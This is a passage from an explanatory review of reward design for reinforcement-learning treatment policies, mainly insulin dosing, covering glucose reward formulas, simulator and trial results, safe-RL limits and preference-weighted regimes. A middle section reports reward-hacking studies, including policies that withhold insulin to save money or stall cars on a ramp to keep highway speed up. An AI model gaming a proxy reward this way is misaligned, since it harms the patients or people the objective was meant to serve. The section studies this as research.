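Although the penalty is steeper for lows, glucose levels of 50 and 250 mg/dL are again equally bad. Both score −140, because 50 is 20 mg/dL below the range and 250 is 70 above it. Khamesian and colleagues took the slopes from earlier work on a glucose-forecasting model, where the weights make forecasts more accurate at the extremes. The slopes were not derived from the harm that lows and highs do. The full reward also includes terms for meals, injections, sleep and repeated actions, with coefficients as high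 as 2,000, while an hour of perfect glucose earns 1,200. The researchers intended glucose to dominate, but whether it does depends on the caps they put on the other terms.

A designer who worries most about severe lows can give them a separate, much larger penalty. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained an insulin pump controller with the reward

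$$R=\begin{cases}-15{,}000 & \text{if } g\le 39\\ 10\,\big(100-\text{risk}(g)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the risk is Kovatchev's and $g$ is the next five-minute reading. A perfect reading earns 1,000 points, so a single reading of 39 or less loses 16,000 compared with a perfect one. A reading of 250 loses 224. One severe reading therefore counts as much as about 71 readings at 250, or six hours.

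Sarkar expects this penalty to force the program to dose very conservatively. Without discounting, however, sparing a patient one hour at 250 mg/dL is worth about 2,700 points, which would justify raising the chance of one severe low reading by up to 17 percentage points. If the severe low lasted six readings, the figure would be about 3 percentage points, which is still a lot of risk for one better hour. The penalty also starts abruptly. Glucose sensors aren't accurate to 1 mg/dL, but a drop from 40 to 39 changes the reward for a reading from 636 points to −15,000.

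One way to compare all these rewards is to count how many hours at 250 mg/dL lose as many points as one hour at a low level. The loss is the difference between a reading's score and the highest score that reward gives any reading.

| Reward | Hours at 250 equal to one hour at 50 | Hours at 250 equal to one hour at 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary time in range | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kovatchev risk | 1.0 | 1.7 |
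| Magni risk | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GUIDE, glucose term only | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sarkar | 1.0 | 71 |

The formulas look very different, but all except Magni's penalize readings of 50 and 250 mg/dL about equally. Suppose a patient is at 250 and a dose will take glucose either to the ideal level or down to 50. If the reward depends only on the resulting reading, equal penalties mean that the dose raises the expected reward even if the low is almost certain. With the Magni function, the dose raises it only if the chance of the low is below about 31%. Doctors could judge that threshold much more easily than the function's exponent of 0.8353.

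### Choosing a reward by correlation

Beolet and colleagues at Diabeloop, which makes an automatic insulin controller, compared several candidate rewards before training a program. They added up the points each reward would have given for each day of each patient's records, then measured how closely these totals followed time in range, time below range and other clinical measures. The candidates included the binary reward, the one from Zhu and colleagues, the Magni function and a triangular reward that peaks at the ideal glucose level. The Magni and triangular rewards followed the clinical measures least closely.

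This test is quick because it needs no training, but it doesn't show whether a reward will train good policies. The binary reward matches time in range perfectly by definition, yet it did badly when the researchers trained programs on it. It gave the program too little information about high glucose, and some of the resulting policies couldn't bring glucose back down after meals. The binary reward gives no credit for lowering glucose from 350 to 200 mg/dL. The program gets its first point only when the reading drops to 180, perhaps hours after the dose that caused the drop, so feedback comes late, as it does with a survival reward. Zhu and colleagues' reward increases with every mg/dL on the way down from 300, and Beolet and colleagues used it for their later experiments.

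A weak correlation doesn't necessarily count against the Magni function either. Patients in these records spent 30.3% of their time above range and only 1.3% below it, so highs account for nearly all the day-to-day differences in time in range. A reward that puts heavy weight on rare lows will, by design, follow time in range less closely. The correlations show which reward agrees best with the clinical measures on days when an existing controller set the doses. They don't establish how much a low should count or what a program will do when it maximizes the reward.

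Beolet and colleagues also used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate clinical measures directly, with a different reward from the one used in training. If a reading in range scores 1 and any other scores 0, the estimated value of a policy is

$$Q=\frac{\text{time in range}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 70 means 70% of the time in range. A second model estimates time below range in the same way, with 1 point for each glucose reading below 70 mg/dL.

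### Results in simulated patients

The best-known diabetes simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, has the approval of the US Food and Drug Administration as a substitute for some preclinical tests. These are some recent results, with all figures as shares of time:

| Policy | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Beolet and colleagues: existing commercial controller | 69.9% | 3.6% |
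| Beolet and colleagues: best learned policy | 74.4% | 2.7% |
| Beolet and colleagues: conservative Q-learning | 57.8% | 9.9% |
| Khamesian and colleagues: random actions | 61.8% | 5.9% |
| Khamesian and colleagues: best learned policy | 85.5% | 0.5% |

Beolet and colleagues trained policies on 6.9 million records from 100 patients and tested them on a simulator. Their best policy improved both measures, so it didn't reduce highs by causing more lows. The reward doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a standard calculator set the insulin for meals and a separate rule stopped all insulin when it predicted a low. The learning method also mattered a great deal. Conservative Q-learning, which assigns low values to doses that are rare in the records, left virtual patients below range almost four times as long as the best method did. But Khamesian and colleagues got their best result from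 a version of conservative Q-learning that also imitates past behavior.

The 85.5% from GUIDE is impressive but needs some caution. Khamesian and colleagues built a simulator for each of 25 patients from the patient's own records, and assumed that patients follow every recommendation exactly. Even random actions kept these virtual patients in range 61.8% of the time. Their glucose was also unusually steady under the best policy, with a standard deviation of only about 15% of the mean, compared with 33% among the patients in Diabeloop's records. Good control explains part of that steadiness, but the forecasting model may also smooth out sudden swings, which would hide lows. It's hard to tell how much the smoothing contributes, even with random actions as a comparison.

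Sarkar's controller did worse on severe events than a standard dosing rule, despite a penalty of −15,000 for them. It kept ten virtual adults in range 69.1% of the time, about the same as the rule's 69.8%, but its failure rate, meaning glucose below 40 or above 600, was 2.79%, compared with 0.35% for the rule. The rule had an advantage because it was given meal information in advance. Sarkar then trained a language model to imitate the controller and added fixed safety limits on the dose. This version raised time in range to 73.5% and lowered the failure rate to 1.60%, which was still more than four times the rule's. Sarkar doesn't list time below range, and a note under the results describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" in an earlier paper, so it isn't clear how many come from new simulations.

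In the older study by Zhu and colleagues, the learned policy raised time in range from 77.6% to 80.9% in virtual adults and from 55.5% to 65.9% in virtual adolescents, with significantly fewer lows. When the pump could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, time in range was 85.6% in adults and 78.8% in adolescents. Much of the conflict between avoiding lows and avoiding highs arises because insulin can only lower glucose. Glucagon lets the program correct an excessive insulin dose, so treating highs aggressively carries less risk.

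The figures for low glucose may be the least reliable part of these results. Beolet and colleagues cite evidence that the Virginia and Padova simulator doesn't accurately model how low glucose develops. They also point to an earlier learned policy that gave little insulin while glucose stayed above 225 after a meal, probably because glucose in its simulator always came down eventually.

### RL-DITR: hospital records and 16 patients

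In type 2 diabetes the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly, and many patients eventually need insulin injections. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a program that sets insulin doses for hospital patients. It was trained on the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment. The program has a patient model, which predicts how glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy, which learns which doses earn the most reward by trying them on the patient model.

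Wang and colleagues describe their reward as the Magni risk function, but the constants they list are Kovatchev's. The formula as printed also has a bracket in the wrong place, which would give every possible reading a score of −1. With the bracket moved, it becomes

$$r(g)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } g<70\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\min\big(15.5,\ 10f(g)^2\big)}{7.75} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This fits the stated range of −1 to 1 and is presumably what they used. A reading of 112 scores 1, a reading of 70 or 180 scores about 0, and anything above about 219 scores −1. Every reading below 70 also scores −1, so readings of 35 and 69 get the same penalty.

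Considered one reading at a time, this reward allows a lot of risk. For a patient at 180, a dose that leads either to 112 or to a low would increase the expected reward as long as the chance of the low was under 50%. For a patient at 250, a dose with the same two possible outcomes would increase it unless the low was certain, however deep the low. The records can also miss lows. They divide each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime, so a low at three in the morning may have gone unmeasured.

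The program probably avoids low glucose for a different reason. During training, Wang and colleagues also penalized it for departing from the doses that doctors had given, which kept its doses close to theirs. This penalty could have carried doctors' caution about lows into the policy, even though the reward includes little of it. The reward formula therefore describes only part of what the program was trained to do.

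In one test of RL-DITR, three specialists agreed on reference doses for 40 patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from these by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), which is almost the gap between an ideal reading and a low one.

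In the final step, RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients for up to five days in 2022. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and accepted 90.2%. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last day. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below range hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had a severe low.

These results are encouraging for safety, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients had come to hospital because their glucose was badly controlled, and with standard meals and close attention they would probably have improved under any competent doctor. Sixteen patients over five days are also far too few to estimate the rate of severe lows. Even if the true rate were one in ten patients, there would be about a 19% chance of having none in a trial of this size.

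### A randomized trial of a related system

Some of the same researchers also ran a randomized trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 149 patients in three Shanghai hospitals to doses from a program called iNCDSS or from senior specialists. iNCDSS came from an earlier project separate from RL-DITR, and Ying and colleagues don't describe it as reinforcement learning, so the trial is only indirect evidence about learned rewards. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials that includes this one, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods.

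Over five days, patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the program as no worse than the specialists if the interval ruled out a deficit of more than 6 points, which it did. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was similar, at 3.3% with the program and 3.1% with the specialists, and neither group had a severe low.

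Like the binary reward, the trial's main outcome does not distinguish high glucose from low. Six percentage points are 86 minutes a day, and the test would count 86 more minutes at 190 the same as 86 more minutes at 50. Ying and colleagues reported lows separately. For time between 54 and 70, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 1.8 percentage points, or about 26 minutes a day. A trial with fewer lows as its main goal would need a limit on that increase, and doctors might want the limit to be much lower than 86 minutes.

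### Insulin4RL: glucose in intensive care

The stress of severe illness often raises glucose in intensive care patients, whether or not they have diabetes. Doctors give them insulin through a continuous drip and adjust the rate after each glucose test. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) collects 376,310 of these decisions into a public dataset, covering 12,209 patients at the Boston hospital that also supplied most of the sepsis records. At each test, the program can keep the rate, stop the drip or change the rate by up to 5 units per hour.

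The dataset keeps the actual time between decisions instead of dividing records into equal steps, which Frost had already found could reverse cause and effect. Future rewards can then be discounted by the minute. At 0.999 per minute, a reading 24 hours from now counts about 24% as much as one now. However, the reward still adds points once per test. If nurses test every 15 minutes during a low and every two hours when a patient is stable, an hour of low glucose adds eight times as many readings to the total as a stable hour. The extra weight on lows could protect patients, but it results from how often nurses test and was not chosen as part of the reward design.

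Frost and Harris also credit Magni for a function with Kovatchev's constants. Their reward is

$$R=\max\big(0.051-0.1f(g)^2,\ 0.51-f(g)^2\big)$$

The paper describes its reward as heavily penalizing low and high glucose, but the printed formula does nearly the opposite. Between about 77 and 165 mg/dL, the reward falls quickly as glucose moves away from 112. Outside that range, the penalty grows ten times more slowly. A fall from 112 to 77 lowers the reward by 0.51 points, while the far more dangerous fall from 77 to 40 lowers it by only 0.31. If the formula used "min" instead of "max", the reward would fall slowly near 112 and quickly at the extremes, as described, and the second fall would lower it by over 3 points. The mistake may be only in the paper, but anyone who reuses the formula should check it first.

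Frost and Harris estimated, using fitted Q-evaluation, that policies learned from the dataset would earn more reward than the doctors did. The best results came from a method that accounted for the actual timing. These estimates share the weaknesses of the sepsis evaluations.

A higher glucose score may not mean that more patients survive. In NICE-SUGAR, a large randomized trial from 2009 that Frost and Harris cite, doctors aimed for either 81 to 108 mg/dL or no more than 180. After 90 days, 27.5% of patients in the tightly controlled group had died, compared with 24.9% in the other group. The Insulin4RL reward is highest at 112, just above the tighter target. The dataset also records survival at five points up to 28 days, so researchers could separately estimate whether a policy with better glucose readings would lead to more deaths.

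## When an insulin controller optimizes the wrong quantity

A program that improves its glucose score while more patients die would be *reward hacking*, the AI safety term for doing well on the reward the designers wrote but badly on the outcome they wanted. Reward hacking is hard to detect in hospital records because nobody has a formula for the desired outcome. In a simulator, researchers can write two rewards, train a program on one, and score it on both. Several groups have done this with virtual patients from a type 1 diabetes simulator, mostly to study AI systems in general rather than to improve insulin treatment.

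### Health risk as the proxy, then as the goal

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine pairs of rewards in four simulated tasks: highway traffic, a COVID-19 response, an Atari game and glucose control. Each pair had a proxy reward, which the program trained on, and a "true reward", which represented what people wanted. The researchers then made the program more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, and tracked both rewards.

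In the glucose task, the program chooses an insulin dose every five minutes based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy reward was a health risk measure from Kovatchev and colleagues. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, which might matter to a patient who struggles to pay for insulin. An emergency visit for low glucose cost $1,350, and a unit of insulin cost $0.32. Larger networks did better on the proxy, with a lower risk of dangerously low glucose, but they used more insulin, which raised the total cost of treatment even after counting the emergency visits avoided.

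The decline in the glucose task was gradual, but in four of the nine pairs of proxy and true rewards, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In one of these four, a traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commute times. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped a car on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the people behind it stuck. Someone watching the trend in small networks could have predicted the gradual decline in the glucose task but not this sudden drop.

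Under the cost objective, one emergency visit counts as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or 12 weeks' supply for someone who uses 50 units a day. These two prices leave out the harm from low blood sugar itself and all the damage from high blood sugar. If only these prices counted, the cheapest treatment would be no insulin, which is fatal in type 1 diabetes. Most doctors would therefore say that the larger networks treated patients better. Pan and colleagues seem to have been undecided about the objective, since their summary table lists it as minimizing health risk.

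*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but reversed the roles, making health risk the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A program trained on this proxy let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Few people would dispute that this is reward hacking, but the reversal shows that the researchers decide which function is "true".

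### Staying close to a policy that already works

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that never made sense, and it has to say how bad a result must be to count. Laidlaw and colleagues do both with a *base policy*, which in the glucose task is a network trained to imitate a standard automatic controller. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and doses that occur under the base policy. A policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy is then reward hacking if

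$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average discounted true reward under $\pi$. In other words, patients would have been better off with the base policy. The threshold is easy to apply, but it sets a low bar if the base policy is poor.

The positive correlation between cost and poor health can disappear during training. An ordinary controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so expensive hours tend to be unhealthy ones, which probably explains why cost looked like a reasonable proxy. A program that saves money by withholding insulin creates cheap but dangerous hours, which rarely occur under the base policy.

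The paper proves a limit on how much harm this can do. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain on the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

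The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and doses differs from the base policy's. For each combination of situation and dose, the squared difference between the two policies' shares of time is divided by the base policy's share, and $\chi^2$ is the sum of these values.

If patients spend 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL under the base policy and 10% under the new one, and nothing else differs, then $\chi^2$ is $0.09^2/0.01+0.09^2/0.99$, or about 0.82. For the theorem to guarantee any true improvement, the proxy score would have to improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.8, or by more than 0.78 with a correlation of 0.5. The same increase in a common situation, from 40% to 49% of the time, would give a $\chi^2$ of only 0.03. The theorem therefore requires a larger proxy improvement when the new policy spends more time in situations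 that the base policy rarely produces.

This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. Developers of chatbots already use a penalty of this kind, but theirs compares the actions the two policies would take in each situation. With insulin, that misses the danger. The program makes 288 decisions a day, and a slightly smaller dose each time looks almost the same at every step, yet glucose can end up far too high. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the situations themselves as well as in the doses. These are the median health scores from five training runs, in thousands, where closer to zero is better:

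| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on different doses | −74.8 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on different situations and doses | −47.6 |
| True reward (not possible in practice) | −43.4 |

The penalty on situations and doses closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, even though the program never received the health score. But the researchers used that score to choose the best strength for each penalty. The weakest penalty they tried gave a result of −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy. The result for the strongest penalty is surprising, since the program could have copied the base policy. It probably reflects imperfect training, because the program can only approximate the distance between the policies.

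The theory gives a formula for the right strength, but using it requires knowing the correlation with the true reward. A hospital that could calculate this correlation would already have a usable measure of what it wants. The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that enter situations the base policy never reaches, so it can't help find a treatment that nobody has tried.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

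Another approach starts from the flawed reward and asks people where it goes wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction $g$ to the proxy:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The method first trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs courses of treatment from this policy with courses from a reference policy, and someone judges which course in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits these judgments, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

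Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method adds two preferences. It keeps the correction close to zero for pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, it favors lowering the score of the worse course over raising the score of the better one. Without this, the program can learn to overvalue whatever the reference policy does, including its mistakes. Both preferences weaken as more answers come in.

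In the glucose task, the proxy reward again measured money, this time the cost of insulin and hospital visits, while the true reward measured health risk. The repaired reward produced better policies than the reference policy and the other methods tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. This is encouraging because the proxy was badly wrong: it penalized the treatment that healthy glucose requires.

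However, no doctor or patient made any of the comparisons. The researchers generated the answers from the health risk function, with some random error. Each round used 1,521 comparisons of glucose records that were up to six days and 16 hours long. At a minute per comparison, a doctor would need about 25 hours per round. Doctors might also judge the records differently. The simulated answers gave each five-minute reading 0.99 times the weight of the one before it. If this weighting restarts with each record, about 94% of the weight falls on the first day, but a doctor would be unlikely to ignore a severe low on the fifth day.

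The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an objective the researchers already had. With real people, the repaired reward would depend on whom they asked, and a patient who rations insulin might prefer the cheaper course in some pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that when they trained a policy on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than during the repair, its health score eventually fell. A correction can remove the errors that one policy exploited but leave others that emerge with more training.

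### Bounding the probability of harm

All these methods still produce a single score to maximize. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, argue that this is a poor way to rule out harm. To add a penalty for low glucose to a reward, the user must balance it against everything else in the reward, which takes expert knowledge or further data analysis. They propose that the user should only have to define the harm and say how often the algorithm may get it wrong. The algorithm must then satisfy

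$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures harm. A policy is unacceptable if its $g$ is above zero, and the user chooses $\delta$, the largest chance of getting such a policy that they will accept. In the diabetes experiment, $g$ was the expected amount of low glucose under the new policy minus the amount under the current one. With $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm would have at most a 5% chance of recommending a change that increases low glucose.

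The algorithm meets this requirement with ordinary statistics, such as Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. In a simplified example, a patient has lows on 30% of days under the current treatment, and the user wants 95% confidence. If researchers had $n$ independent days under a new treatment, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true share of days with lows at no more than the observed share plus $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. That margin is 13 percentage points for 90 days and 9 points for 180, so after 90 days the new treatment would pass only if the patient had lows on 17% of days or fewer. The real problem is harder because the recorded days come from the old treatment, so the algorithm has to rely on off-policy evaluation.

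Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before meals. They compared it with a similar, standard algorithm that maximized a reward with a penalty for low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the standard algorithm changed the treatment every time and often increased lows despite the penalty. The new algorithm never increased lows, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. With no failures in 200 trials, its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

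The guarantee doesn't rule out all harm. It limits an average, so a patient can still have a bad night. It also compares the new treatment with the current one, which may already cause too many lows. The choice of $g$ matters too, since a measure that counted only how often lows occur would permit fewer but deeper ones. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't prevent a harm the user never thought of.

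### Limits learned on one patient

The bound also depends on data from the person who will receive the treatment. Researchers in "safe" reinforcement learning often instead train a policy in a simulator, with a limit on its average cost, and then use the finished policy elsewhere. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether such limits hold for new patients.

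The researchers used eight standard methods and nine groups of virtual patients. The groups were children, adolescents and adults in each of three categories: type 1 diabetes, type 2 treated with a pump, and type 2 without a pump. They trained each policy to recommend insulin and meals for one patient from its group, then tested it on nine others for seven simulated days. The goal was to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time, with an average Kovatchev risk below 5.

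Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient, but none met either target on the new patients. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day on average. For one method, FOCOPS, it fell from 88.1% to 75.4%, and average risk rose from 3.5 to 6.3. The eighth method controlled glucose badly for every patient.

Some of these methods, such as PPO-Lag, show how a limit met in training can fail to carry over to a new patient. PPO-Lag turns the limit into a weighted penalty, raising the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it once the policy complies. This fits the policy to both the limit and one patient's response to insulin. A more sensitive patient then gets doses from the same policy, with no further adjustment to the weight. Training on one patient is a harsh test, though, and a developer with records from hundreds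 of people might see a smaller drop.

Kwon and colleagues tested a remedy called a *shield*, which checks the policy's recommendations during use:

- If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin.
- Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small forecasting errors had caused it to overreact in this range.
- At 80 or above, it forecasts glucose for the policy's most likely recommendations and makes the policy less likely to choose any that would take glucose below 80 or too high.

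The forecasting model adapts to each patient from recent readings, so the shield can respond to a patient's sensitivity to insulin without retraining the policy. These are the changes in time in range for the new patients:

| Type of diabetes | Average change across the eight methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | −0.2 to +8.1 |
| Type 2 with a pump | +7.8 points | +2.0 to +14.2 |
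| Type 2 without a pump | +4.4 points | +0.7 to +11.8 |

The shield improved most policies, but usually by less than their performance had dropped on new patients. The gains of 13 to 14 points that the paper's abstract highlights are for two methods in type 2 patients with pumps. When patients had no pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three of the methods. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse, because large corrections for high glucose caused lows, which then led to extra meals and new highs.

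The paper also proves that if the forecast is rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high, any recommendation that passes the check will rarely take glucose below 70. The shield as tested offers less protection because it makes no forecasts between 60 and 80, and above 80 it discourages dangerous recommendations without forbidding them. The forecasts were off by about 3 mg/dL on average in the simulator, but an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make them wrong when the patient most needs them.

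### What a limit decides

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Someone must still choose the limits, as in the type 2 insulin trial described earlier, but a doctor can at least check afterward whether a policy complied with them.

A limit also treats patients differently from a weight. Take two invented patients, each with a choice of two doses:

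| | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, lower dose | 1% | 35% |
| Patient A, higher dose | 4% | 22% |
| Patient B, lower dose | 3% | 40% |
| Patient B, higher dose | 5% | 22% |

If time below 70 mg/dL is limited to 4%, a program that otherwise minimizes high glucose gives patient A the higher dose and patient B the lower one. The higher dose prevents 4.3 hours of high glucose in A for each extra hour of low glucose. It would prevent nine hours in B, but it would also put B over the limit. If the reward instead counted an hour of low glucose as equal to five hours of high glucose, the program would give A the lower dose and B the higher one.

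The limit makes sense if lows become much more dangerous as they become more common, or if B can't feel them coming. If each hour of low glucose does about the same harm, the limit keeps B from accepting more lows in exchange for a reduction in highs that would be worth it. Setting a limit doesn't show which of these is true, so the doctor still has to judge how bad lows are compared with highs.

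Weights can also matter again when a program can't satisfy every limit. Suppose the shield forecasts that every available dose will take glucose either too low or too high. It penalizes all of them, and the relative size of its two penalties helps determine which dose the patient gets. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by keeping the current treatment whenever the data can't support a safe change. As a result, a new patient might stay on a poor insulin regimen for three to six months before the algorithm has enough data to improve it.

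## Policies that leave the weights open

A designer can leave open how bad one outcome is compared with another. The program can work out which treatment is best for each possible answer, and the doctor and patient can then choose. *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) proposed a method of this kind. The method reports which preferences would make each treatment the best choice, whereas the usual approach is to ask how much a patient cares about each outcome and then recommend one treatment.

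### Finding the weight at which the recommendation switches

Suppose that two outcomes matter in treating schizophrenia, relief from symptoms and functioning in daily life, and that higher scores are better on both. The reward is

$$R_d=(1-d)\times\text{symptom relief}+d\times\text{functioning}$$

where $d$ runs from 0 (only symptoms count) to 1 (only functioning counts). Treatment A has expected scores of 0.8 for symptom relief and 0.2 for functioning, and treatment B has 0.5 and 0.6. Their expected rewards are

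$$A:\ 0.8-0.6d\qquad\qquad B:\ 0.5+0.1d$$

A and B score equally when $0.3=0.7d$, or $d=0.43$. A is better below that value and B above it. B provides 0.3 points less symptom relief than A but 0.4 points more functioning, so it suits anyone who would give up at least 0.75 points of relief for one point of functioning. A third treatment that scored 0.2 for relief and 0.7 for functioning would replace B as the best choice above $d=0.75$. A fourth that scored 0.3 and 0.4 would never be best, because B scores higher on both outcomes.

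The method also handles sequences of treatments. Each treatment's reward is a straight line in $d$, and the best available reward at each value of $d$ is given by the highest line. The program works backward from the last decision, averaging these best rewards over the conditions a patient might be in. The averages still consist of straight pieces, so the program only has to store the values of $d$ where two pieces meet. The same researchers' *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* reports about 3,000 of these points for 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions, compared with a theoretical maximum of 15 million. The calculation took under seven seconds.

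### A decision aid from a schizophrenia trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs with 1,460 patients. The trial assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs, and those who stopped it could move to a second randomly assigned drug. This avoids the main weakness of the sepsis records, in which doctors chose who got which treatment. The two outcomes were symptoms and body mass index (BMI), because the drugs that relieve symptoms best also tend to cause the most weight gain. The researchers turned the results into a simple decision aid, part of which looks like this:

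| Patient | Strong preference for symptom relief | Mild preference for symptom relief | Mild preference for weight control | Strong preference for weight control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drug, milder symptoms | Olanzapine | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
| First drug, severe symptoms | Olanzapine | Olanzapine | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
| Second drug, milder symptoms | Clozapine | Clozapine | Clozapine, risperidone or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
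| Second drug, severe symptoms | Clozapine | Clozapine | Clozapine | Clozapine or ziprasidone |

In the last row, only patients with a strong concern about weight gain have an alternative to clozapine. But clozapine is much more toxic than the other drugs, and doctors treat it as a last resort. Leaving the weights open gives patients a say only over the outcomes that the designer included in the reward. Weight gain is the only side effect included here, so no value of $d$ can express a patient's worry about clozapine's other harms.

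The fuller analysis in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) shows that the choice of outcomes affects which drugs can be ruled out. With only symptoms and BMI as outcomes, perphenazine and quetiapine were never the best first drug, whatever the patient's preferences or symptoms. The paper suggests that such results could help decide which drugs to make available. But when the researchers added quality of life as a third outcome, they could no longer rule out any first drug for every patient. They also didn't calculate the uncertainty in these results or correct for missing data, so chance could have ruled out a good drug.

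The value of $d$ also means little without units. Multiplying the functioning scores in the example by 50 would move the switch from A to B from 0.43 to about 0.015. The treatments and the trade-off between them would be the same, but a patient who set a slider to 0.1, expecting to favor symptom relief, would now get B. Lizotte and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by multiplying the BMI reward by 50, which confined the ranges for two of the three recommended drugs to a small interval near zero. They had put both outcomes on a percentile scale to make a one-to-one exchange seem moderate. A decision aid would be easier to understand if it stated the exchange in clinical units, such as kilograms gained for a given drop in symptoms.

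### Recommending two treatments when neither is clearly better

Patients may find it hard to say how much of one outcome they would trade for another. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) instead uses a "clinically significant difference" for each outcome separately, which is the smallest difference that would lead a doctor to change the treatment if everything else stayed the same. It is written $\Delta_Y$ for outcome $Y$ and $\Delta_Z$ for outcome $Z$.

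Let $r_Y$ and $r_Z$ be treatment A's expected advantage over B on the two outcomes, with negative numbers where A is worse. The rule recommends A alone if

$$r_Y\ge\Delta_Y\ \text{and}\ r_Z>-\Delta_Z,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_Z\ge\Delta_Z\ \text{and}\ r_Y>-\Delta_Y$$

The rule recommends A alone if A is significantly better on one outcome and not significantly worse on the other, and B alone if B meets the same test against A. Otherwise it returns both treatments, and the doctor and patient choose.

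Take the earlier sepsis example, in which a reward based only on survival chose the high dose despite much more kidney damage. Suppose doctors consider 1 percentage point significant for death and 5 points significant for kidney damage. The first row is that example, and the others vary it:

| High dose compared with low dose | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Deaths 0.1 points lower, kidney damage 25 points higher | Low dose |
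| Deaths 2 points lower, kidney damage 25 points higher | Either |
| Deaths 2 points lower, kidney damage 4 points higher | High dose |
| Deaths 0.5 points lower, kidney damage 4 points higher | Either |

The first two answers seem sensible, but the thresholds involve value judgments. If the high dose lowered deaths by 0.9 percentage points, the rule would recommend only the low dose in the first row, even though the high dose would save nine more lives per 1,000 patients. In the third row, a patient who dreads dialysis might prefer the low dose, but the rule excludes it.

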